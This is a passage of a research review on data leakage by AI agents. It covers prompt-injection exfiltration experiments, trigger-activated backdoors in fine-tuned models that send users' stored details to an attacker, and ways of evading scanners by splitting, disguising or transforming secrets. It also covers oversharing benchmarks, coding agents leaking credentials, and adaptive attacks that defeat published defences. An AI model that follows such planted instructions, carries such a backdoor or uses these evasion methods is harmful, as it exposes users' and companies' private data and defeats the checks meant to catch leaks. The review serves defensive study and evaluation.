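The incidents show that these thefts are possible, but not how often an attempt succeeds. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that automatically previewed web pages. In every test, the user asked for a summary of a page. The researchers placed a secret in the agent's context and instructions in the page's title, description, body text or link text. They recorded every request that reached a simulated attacker's server.

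The agent sent at least one such request in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. It sent none in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed those attacks.

In half the runs, the agent was instructed to split the secret into four parts and send each part separately. This made the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when the agent was instructed to send the secret whole. Some of the 77% may have delivered only part of the secret.

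Splitting also made the theft harder to detect. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26% of the split runs and 97% of the others. The exact size of this drop is doubtful, because the paper gives an even lower figure for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition. But splitting can still get past a scanner that checks each request separately, since a quarter of an access key may not match any pattern.

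These success rates probably overstate the risk to a current commercial agent. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is small and old, and the agent had almost no instructions beyond how to call its tools. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, but none of the 720 injection attempts described earlier succeeded against newer Claude models running auto mode. The finding about harmless-looking answers is more likely to apply to current agents, because an agent can make a request without mentioning it in its reply.

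Lan and colleagues also tested defences, with 30 runs each. Warning the model not to follow instructions from web pages reduced the share of runs with a leak from 100% to 67%. A destination allow-list blocked every request, but the attacker's domain was not on the list, so the test didn't cover leaks through an allowed domain, as in EchoLeak.

### Backdoored models

Unlike the attacks described so far, a backdoored model can leak data without an outsider getting text or a link to the agent or its user. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. For example, Che and colleagues trained models to reveal a secret in response to an unrelated phrase. In an agent, a backdoor can produce tool calls as well as text.

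Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who fine-tunes an open model for a profession and publishes it as a helpful specialist. A company downloads the model and gives it a search tool and a memory of past conversations. When a user's question contains certain ordinary words from that profession, the model reads the user's stored details, sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like a search for documentation, and still answers the question.

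Zhang and Pei built such backdoors into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, aimed at livestreamers, people caring for Alzheimer's patients and students of AI. The backdoor activated on more than 94% of the questions that contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. A company that tested one of these models with ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

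Two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, didn't stop the theft. The researchers used them to check the text returned by searches, and about 99% of the attacker's plain, relevant responses passed. Neither filter inspected outgoing requests in these tests, so the results are little evidence of how well that kind of filtering works. The model also encoded the stolen details, so a scanner looking for a name or an email address in its usual form could miss them.

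The attacker's server can also return text that prompts the model to ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns with a fully cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details. They calculated this figure from other results rather than measuring it, and their formula gives only five or six. If the user often changed the subject or declined to answer, the attacker would get far less.

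A company could prevent this kind of theft by separating the agent's access to memory from its ability to contact outside servers. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent would not prevent it, because the model itself is the untrusted component. The company assistant described earlier is exposed if the company started from a model of unknown origin or let an outside supplier fine-tune the model. Zhang and Pei made their own backdoored models, so their results don't show how many such models are already in circulation.

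### How much real theft is there?

Published accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak describe attacks by researchers. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Microsoft can check this better than its customers can, because its own servers made the final requests. However, nobody can search old logs for an attack they don't know about, and a provider may not keep its logs for long.

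Incident databases can make the record look worse than it is. In April 2026, the firm Capsule Security reported that outsiders could use public forms to make agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce leak company data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) calls these flaws "exploited in practice". But the entry is weak evidence of a real theft, because its summary is AI-generated and it names only Capsule's researchers as finding or using the flaws.

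Most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. The flaws were real, since Microsoft and Salesforce fixed them, but their severity is less certain. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. This preparation may or may not have led to thefts. Lan and colleagues made the malicious web pages in their experiment themselves, so it can't show how common such pages are. Their 88% is the chance of a leak once a particular weak agent has opened such a page. A company's risk also depends on how often its agent comes across one.

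Finding new flaws is also getting easier. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team found that any extension in a user's browser could fake a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Cato used AI agents to design tests for ReLeak and analyse Copilot's refusals, and criminals can do the same.

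To find out whether its agent has leaked data, a company therefore needs, in addition to firewall logs, a record of every tool call with its full arguments, every address in the agent's replies and every file the agent created. If the agent runs in the cloud, the company also needs the provider's record of the requests that the provider's servers made afterwards.

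## How often do agents disclose too much without being attacked?

In an October 2026 test with no attacker, agents disclosed something inappropriate in 33% to 94% of tasks, depending on the agent. The test included only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so everyday rates are probably much lower. In a workplace test that didn't select tasks this way, older models leaked in 16% to 51% of cases. Privacy instructions reduce these leaks but don't eliminate them, and sometimes make the agent leave out information the recipient needs.

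### Contextual integrity

Almost any private fact can be appropriately shared with someone, so researchers can't define a leak by the fact alone. Most use contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises the theory, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to a loan officer, and usually not to the patient's employer.

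*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an information flow by five parameters: who the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of data it is, and the condition under which it is shared (the transmission principle).

Suppose a client emails Priya, an employee of the company described earlier, to arrange a meeting with her and her colleague Tom. While looking for a date, the assistant finds a message from Tom to HR. It tells the client that Tom is on medical leave after surgery until 9 March and suggests the 12th.

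| Parameter | Tom's message | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Tom | Tom |
| Sender | Tom | The assistant, for Priya |
| Recipient | Personnel department | Client |
| Data type | Reason for absence and return date | Reason for absence and return date |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange leave | To arrange a meeting |

The second flow carries the same data as the first, but it is improper because the client only needs to know that Tom is unavailable until 9 March. A pattern scanner would probably not flag the reply.

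Changing a single detail can make an improper disclosure proper. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learns from John's personal calendar that he is looking for another job. The agent shouldn't mention this to John's manager, but doing so would be acceptable if the same fact came from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

### Tests without an attacker

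Tests for excessive disclosure without an attack give an agent an ordinary request, some data it needs and some it should withhold. They also have to measure helpfulness, because an agent could avoid every leak by sending nothing.

Shao and colleagues built 493 scenarios from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers. Each model received a record of an agent's earlier steps and had to write the final one, such as sending an email. Even when instructed to preserve privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 38.7%.

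*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents follow data minimisation, the principle of using sensitive data only where the task requires it. The agents carried out 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. In one task, an agent had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment, and it also mentioned that someone called Rachel would soon be absent. Leaks were most common when the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, which is similar to writing an email, but in only one of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

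Leaks also accumulate when an assistant remembers facts about its user. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models about 147 facts about each of ten invented people, then had them write messages to recipients such as landlords and insurers. They counted a fact as leaked once a model revealed it in any task where it didn't belong. For GPT-5, the share of leaked facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it did every task five times. GPT-5 usually kept to the right subject but often failed to pick out the relevant details. In messages to a financial aid office, for instance, it shared most of the financial facts the office needed and some that the office didn't need.

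The test by Fu and colleagues most closely matches the company assistant's situation. By default, each of its 125 invented workplace cases contains four items the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't see. Fu and colleagues chose the cases for realism, not because a model had leaked on them. GPT-5 disclosed at least one sensitive item in 27.8% of cases, and rates across the nine models ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it passed on only about half of what the recipients needed. Models leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates.

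*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across applications such as email, calendars and customer records, running each task five times. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations of a model and the agent software around it.

| Model and software | Tasks completed | Leaked in first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
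| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues also had a model reword the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own. This is another reason to expect lower rates of oversharing in an office. None of the requests were for the protected data.

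Agents complete tasks at nearly identical rates, so a company can't tell from an agent's competence whether it will leak data. Leakage also depends on the software running the model. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

The rates in the last column are lower than they would be if every task were equally likely to leak. If every task had a 32.5% chance of leaking in each run, 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs of the best agent, but only 46% did. Leaks are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and a company that reruns its own common tasks a few times has a good chance of finding the worst ones.

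Agents leaked obviously sensitive data least often. On average, the twelve agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Pattern scanners have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so they are poorly suited to catching the agents' mistakes.

### Knowing the norm and breaking it

A model can correctly answer that sharing an item would be wrong and then share it while carrying out a task. Shao and colleagues found this by asking models whether sharing each item was acceptable, then having them write the message. Zharmagambetov and colleagues did the same with their own tasks.

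| Model | Approved the disclosure when asked | Leaked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 25% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 12% |

The gap is large for two of the models, nearly absent for GPT-4 Turbo and reversed for the Llama models. The paper describes a gap for all five, but its comparison seems to contain an error, because the column for acting repeats the models' task-completion scores. The figures above come from the paper's main results instead, and they still support the conclusion that a company can't judge an agent's discretion by quizzing it.

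One likely reason for the gap is that the question draws attention to the norm. A request to arrange a meeting doesn't mention privacy, and Tom's surgery is a natural explanation for the delay.

### Credentials in coding agents' files

A program's configuration file often lists harmless settings next to a database password. A coding agent that needs one setting may open the whole file, which puts the password in its context. The agent can then copy the password into a log, a later prompt or a commit (a saved set of code changes).

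In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that a coding assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked live passwords. When it couldn't find one file, it collected the computer's variables instead. The findings appear to come from NordLayer, a security vendor, and the headline relies on the assistant's own confession. Models can give false accounts of what they did, so this case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

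Other secrets leak through the agent's records. Claude Code asks for permission before running a command, and if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command in a settings file, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Any password in the command is saved too, and some developers publish the file with their code.

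Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories (online collections of code). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that 1,122 were in local settings files and another 1,160 were in shared settings, the repositories' history and stored transcripts of agent chats. Excluding the settings files from commits would prevent leaks through those files, and so would scanning for keys before publishing. Improving the model's behavior wouldn't, because the software writes the files.

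Agents also publish images. Markovic (2026) reports that AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations to public GitHub repos. A scanner that reads only text would miss them.

These counts show that the leaks are real and numerous, but people also publish passwords by accident. To tell whether agents leak secrets more often than people do, one would need to compare the share of AI-assisted commits that contain a secret with the share of other commits that do.

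### What reduces oversharing

Several of these teams also tested remedies, as did Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) in *PrivacyAlign*. In the table, the GPT-4o results come from Zharmagambetov and colleagues, the GPT-5 results from Fu and colleagues, the three-model averages from Goel and Gurevych, and the rest from Tamber and colleagues. For GPT-4o, helpfulness means tasks completed; for GPT-5, it means the share of needed items passed on; and for the others, it means responses that included what the task required.

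| Remedy | Model | Leaks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the data before the agent reads it | GPT-4o | 36.2% → 14.2% | 45.5% → 42.7% |
| Privacy instructions with worked examples | GPT-4o | 36.2% → 8.5% | 45.5% → 41.5% |
| General privacy instruction | GPT-5 | 27.8% → 21.3% | 93.0% → 81.0% |
| Instruction to reason about sender and recipient | GPT-5 | 27.8% → 22.1% | 93.0% → 84.9% |
| Three more specific instructions, tested separately | Average of three | 37.7% → 12.5–15.4% | 63.2% → 78.9–86.3% |
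| Filter each message after the agent drafts it | Average of three | 37.7% → 10.2% | 63.3% → 22.5% |
| Privacy instruction | GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 81.7% → 82.5% |
| Privacy instruction | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 89.2% → 83.5% |
| Training on human judgements | Nemotron 4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | 46.6% → 48.8% |

The most reliable way to stop the assistant from mentioning Tom's surgery is to give it a calendar tool that returns only free and busy times, and no access to his messages for this task, because it can't disclose what it never reads. However, someone has to decide in advance which fields each task needs, and the assistant can't help with a task nobody anticipated.

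Giving an agent less data may even make it more helpful. When Fu and colleagues went from one needed and one sensitive item to twelve of each, GPT-5 leaked in more cases and passed on a smaller share of what the recipient needed. Part of the rise in leaks is due to there being more secrets to leak, but having more needed items doesn't automatically lower the share passed on.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues approximated this approach by having a model remove unnecessary data first. They call the results unsatisfactory, which seems harsh, since the filter cut GPT-4o's leaks by three-fifths and reduced task completion by less than three points. Filtering afterwards did much worse in Goel and Gurevych's test. The filter didn't know the task, so it also deleted details the recipient needed.

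**Privacy instructions** are easy to add and always reduced leaks in the table, but their effect on helpfulness varied widely. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models told to be careful tended to share either everything or nothing. Goel and Gurevych, who in one version told the agent to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, got the best results. Helpfulness rose, perhaps partly because one of the three models, GPT-5.4, had refused 42% of tasks without the instruction and so had a lot of room to improve.

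Users can increase leakage without meaning to. In tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 leaked more when the user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough answer. When the user also listed sources to consult, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and the messages contained less of what the recipient needed.

**Training on contextual norms.** Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to judge pairs of agent responses and comment on what each response leaked or left out. They then trained small models with rewards from a judge model that could read those comments. Training halved Nemotron 4B's leaks, but two thirds of its responses still leaked something or left out something important. A different reward based on the same judgements cut leaks about as much but made the model omit more.

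This method is limited because people disagree about what information is appropriate to share. Pairs of annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a response leaked information. A company can settle some of these disagreements for its own agent by writing rules, such as never telling clients why someone is absent.

Training for other purposes can undo some of this caution. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be helpful can make it worse at judging which remembered facts belong in a message. It might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The company fine-tuned its assistant to answer customers helpfully, so it should test the fine-tuned model for oversharing, regardless of how the original model scored.

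## Can a model or a filter recognise an attempt to steal data?

Models and filters recognise most attacks that resemble familiar ones, which makes theft harder but does not rule it out. The most resistant models now withstand at least 90% of attacks in a demanding independent test. But when researchers adapted their attacks to particular defences, they defeated all twelve defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time.

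### How recognition works

Developers train most models to rank instructions by source, with text from tools ranked last. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a user's message that contradicts the developer's instructions, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking source.

Defensive fine-tuning trains a model on examples of attacks. SecAlign, a 2025 method, pairs each input containing a planted instruction with two answers. One answer does the user's task and the other obeys the planted instruction, and training makes the model more likely to give the first. The developer also puts untrusted text in its own labelled part of the input.

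Developers can mark untrusted text without training the model. They surround a fetched page with tags or random characters and instruct the model to treat everything inside as data. A related method repeats the user's request after the page, so that the model reads the request last.

A classifier on incoming content checks each page or email before the agent's model reads it. It may be a small model trained on known attacks, such as Meta's PromptGuard, or a general-purpose model that the developer asks whether a text looks malicious. A simpler filter measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, then

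$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\right)$$

Garbled text has a high perplexity, so a filter can block anything above a threshold, but an attack in fluent English has an ordinary perplexity and gets through.

Scanners on outgoing content look for the data instead of the attack, using the pattern rules and exact matching that DLP products use.

Evertz and colleagues tested several of these methods on agents with email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They built ten agents from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tried 14 kinds of attack across 20 arrangements of the tools. Every agent leaked the secret to at least one kind of attack. The larger models generally leaked more, partly because the smallest often failed to use the tools at all.

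They then added five defences (two ways of marking text and three incoming filters), one at a time, to the four agents whose models were specially trained to use tools. The defences cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.7, depending on the model, but Llama 3.1 70B still leaked in 24% of trials. These are averages over all five defences, so they don't show which worked best.

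Connecting a tool made the models worse at keeping secrets. Attacks on Llama 3.1 70B extracted the secret 22% of the time when it was in the model's instructions and the model had no tools, and 63% of the time when it was in a tool that the model could call. Without tools, neither of the two models tested revealed the secret in reply to harmless questions.

### A theft worded as routine work

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses an obvious request to steal data also refuses the same request in less obvious words. An agent had to summarise a web page. The agent's context also held a fake access token and a rule against revealing the token or sending it anywhere except one trusted address. The agent took a single step, either calling a tool for sending data or replying to the user. The tool only recorded what it received, so no data left the computer.

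Each trial tested the agent on a clean page and on a page with planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret token private with the clean page and leaked it with the other. One set of attacks openly told the agent to disclose the token, in ten different ways. The other set either presented the disclosure as a routine part of processing the page or made the attacker's address look like the trusted one.

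| Model | Leaks, openly worded attacks | Leaks, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

A company that ran only the first set would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe. The 40% is an average over eight versions, including one without a disguise. GPT-4o never leaked on three of them and always leaked on two.

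Small changes of wording mattered just as much. Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the two most effective versions in five ways, and the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of these five at random would have a 96% chance of including one that worked. That figure overstates a real attacker's chances, because the attacker would first have to know which version to rewrite. Rewrites of the other version worked only 14% of the time on average, and 13 newly invented disguises failed in all 130 trials. Working attacks are apparently hard to invent but easy to vary, so a single published example can be useful to many attackers.

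The agent's rule against disclosure made little difference. When Rahman and Kim removed it, GPT-4o still ignored every openly worded attack, and its leak rate on the disguised ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. The 31.9% comes from repeating the test that had given 40%, so the results vary considerably between runs. GPT-4o seems to have reacted to suspicious words in the page and treated instructions without them as part of the task.

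### Familiar attacks and unfamiliar ones

Ye and colleagues' measurements of models' internal activity, described earlier, may explain such results. They suggest that models resist planted instructions mostly by matching the text to attacks from their training, which works only if the new attack looks like the old ones. The other way to resist, recognising that the text came from a web page and therefore carries no authority, would work against any wording.

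One test used an agent that had access to a file of secrets and was summarising a web page. Ordinary instructions planted in the page made most models upload the file in 0% to 2% of attempts, and one model in 26%. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Models normally act on the conclusions of their reasoning, and they apparently identified text as their own reasoning by its style rather than its label.

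A related test used harmful requests instead of data theft. Rewriting the fake reasoning in a different style, while keeping the argument the same, cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. Replacing a plausible argument with an absurd one made almost no difference.

Developers can also train models to resist this attack, but Ye and colleagues warn of side effects. A model trained to distrust uploads will also hesitate when its user asks for one, and training it to distrust text that resembles its own reasoning may make it less willing to act on its real reasoning.

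SecAlign had the same weakness against unfamiliar attacks. Rahman and Kim tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with a different agent design from their first experiment, so the figures in this table can be compared only with each other.

| Defence | Leaks, disguised attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Planner and reader split | 0% |

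SecAlign was working as intended, since it blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the undefended model followed it every time. But its makers trained it to answer questions about text, not to guard a secret while calling tools, so the test shows that its protection doesn't carry over to a new task. The table is weak evidence that SecAlign or the separate channel made matters worse, because each figure comes from one run. The paper reports a variation between runs of about 13 points, but its counts for two identical runs differ by 13 trials out of 160, which is 8 points.

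The last two defences don't depend on recognising an attack. The allow-list blocks any request to an unapproved address, and the split gives the web page to one component and the secret to another. Their results of zero leaks follow almost directly from these designs. The split still produced a usable summary in nine of ten runs with clean pages, but summarising is an easy case because the agent's plan doesn't depend on what the page contains. For openly worded attacks, the paper gives the split's leak rate as 0 in 100 in one place and 1 in 100 in another.

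### Filters told what to look for

A model can recognise an attack when asked to check for one, even if it follows such attacks when working as an agent. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether each page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages with disguised attacks and none of the clean ones. When the same model worked as the agent, it had leaked secrets in 62.5% of trials.

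The detector had a single task, and its instructions listed the behaviours to look for. That list seems to matter a lot. When the agent was given a rule that listed the same behaviours and forbade disclosure in any form, GPT-4o's leaks fell from 31.9% to none in 120 trials. Without the phrase forbidding disclosure in any form, the agent leaked in 48.8% of a smaller set of trials. The broad phrase prevented the leaks, but nobody can be sure that a model will apply it when data is disguised in a new way.

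The perfect score is therefore an upper limit. The clean pages were also an easy test for false alarms. Genuine technical documentation often tells readers to include an access token in a request, so a detector like this could interrupt a coding agent much more often.

OpenAI's finished product, ChatGPT, also did better than its model alone. Rahman and Kim put a fake secret into their own ChatGPT conversations and asked for summaries of pages containing disguised attacks. ChatGPT leaked the secret in none of 48 valid trials, although some of the same attacks had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. The product may have used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, and the test can't show which. Rahman and Kim checked only whether ChatGPT's reply contained the secret, which is probably the easiest kind of leak to block. With 48 trials, the true leak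 rate could still be as high as 7%.

### Scanners and disguised data

An outgoing scanner only has to find the secret, not recognise the attack, so the attacker can't evade it by changing the attack's wording. However, the attacker can evade it by having the agent apply any reversible transformation to the secret before sending it.

Rahman and Kim gave their scanner the exact secret to look for, which is an unusual advantage. They tested GPT-4o with one plain version of the secret and five transformed versions, 20 times each. The agent leaked in 56.7% of trials without the scanner and 50.0% with it. This small improvement came entirely from the plain version, which the scanner always blocked. The transformed versions leaked in 60% of trials with or without the scanner.

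An improved scanner first reversed the transformations that its makers had anticipated, then looked for the secret. It stopped all six versions. The researchers then tried three transformations that it was not built to reverse, and one got through every time. The other two produced no leaks with or without the scanner, so those tests don't show that it can stop them.

The attacker can only use transformations that the model can carry out. GPT-4o reliably performed five of six when asked directly. More capable models can probably perform more, so this weakness may grow as models improve. The incoming detector still flagged all 30 pages that contained instructions to use transformations it had not seen, because each page also had to include an instruction to send the secret somewhere. Combining the two checks helps a company more than improving the outgoing scanner alone.

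Detection would be harder for a real company's scanner, because it often doesn't have the exact secret to search for. It can also miss paraphrases and secrets that the agent sends in several pieces. Rahman and Kim couldn't test split secrets, because their agent took only one step.

All these rates come from tests of one artificial secret on models that are old by late 2026 standards, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would leak. The scanner's failure is more general, since it would miss the same transformed text whichever model produced it.

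### When the attacker adapts

Most published defences looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) argued that this is the wrong test, because a real attacker will study the defence and change tactics. They attacked twelve defences, ten of which were meant to stop prompt injection. Their automated attacks wrote a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write better ones.

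| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | A later version of SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify incoming text | Above 90% each |
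| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a simple task along with the suspicious text and raises an alarm if the text disrupts the task. The attacks got past it every time.

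The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. Some tests did not involve stolen data. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model output a chosen phrase. The tests of agents are closer to the theft of company data, because the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action with its tools.

The classifiers failed partly because successful attacks often looked harmless. A planted text might present the action the attacker wants as a company procedure, and a classifier that has no information about the company's real procedures can't identify this one as false. Making the classifier stricter would block more genuine messages. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks.

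These attackers had more help than most criminals would have. The automated attacks on classifiers could use the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who emails a company's assistant normally gets no such score. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on a private copy, and most attacks on MELON succeeded even when the attacker did not know how it worked.

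People were more effective than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who had only limited information about the defences. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded at every task, though many individual attempts failed. This should still worry a company with valuable data, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

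### How often current models fall for attacks

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than the ones in these studies, although none is immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* inserted attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks tried to steal data, encrypt files for ransom or change a system without permission. The table shows eight of the 22 models.

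| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins are too wide to separate neighbouring models near the top, but the gap between the top and the bottom is real. The test does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). PromptArmor, a security firm, advertises the benchmark as achieving the highest attack rates on leading models, so it had a reason to choose effective attacks. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed in an ordinary inbox, but they are useful for comparing how models handle difficult attacks.

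Developers' own tests often give lower attack success rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection but 97.13% against instructions planted in outside content, the kind that matters when an agent reads a stranger's email. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 of the planted instructions succeeded.

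According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. PromptArmor measured a much higher rate, 10.0%, for the newer Fable 5.2. The tasks, attacks and safeguards all differ, so the newer model isn't necessarily worse. A company should look for a rate measured on work like its own.

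The setting can matter more than the model, even within one developer's tests. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between two of its predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a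 reassuring headline.

### What a low rate is worth

Repeated attempts also make attacks on Opus 4.6 more likely to succeed. In the graphical setting, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th.

If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have passed 78% after about eight attempts. It took far longer because some targets are much harder than others, and repeating a hopeless attack achieves little. Success also depends on how the attack is worded. A rate of 5% could mean that every attack has a small chance, or that one attack in twenty nearly always works and the rest never do. In the second case, sending twenty different emails is far more likely to succeed than sending the same email twenty times. The disguised attacks on GPT-4o were closer to the second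 case.

Developers can reasonably argue that lowering the success rate of attacks still matters. Many attackers are opportunists who send one message to thousands of targets and never adapt it. Against them, cutting the success rate to a tenth prevents about nine-tenths of the thefts. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make a similar case for classifiers, which are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks, though determined attackers get past them.

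Lower success rates also mean that a determined attacker has to make more attempts. At the rates in the office test, and assuming attempts are independent, an attacker would need two attempts for a better than even chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and nine against GPT-6 Astra. Each extra email gives the company or its provider another chance to notice the attack, if someone investigates the failed attempts.

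Switching the company assistant to a more resistant model would therefore do a lot to protect the personnel files from a mass-mailed attack. It would protect them much less from a competitor who has bought the same product and can test attacks in private until one works.

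## Which restrictions still protect data when the model has been deceived?

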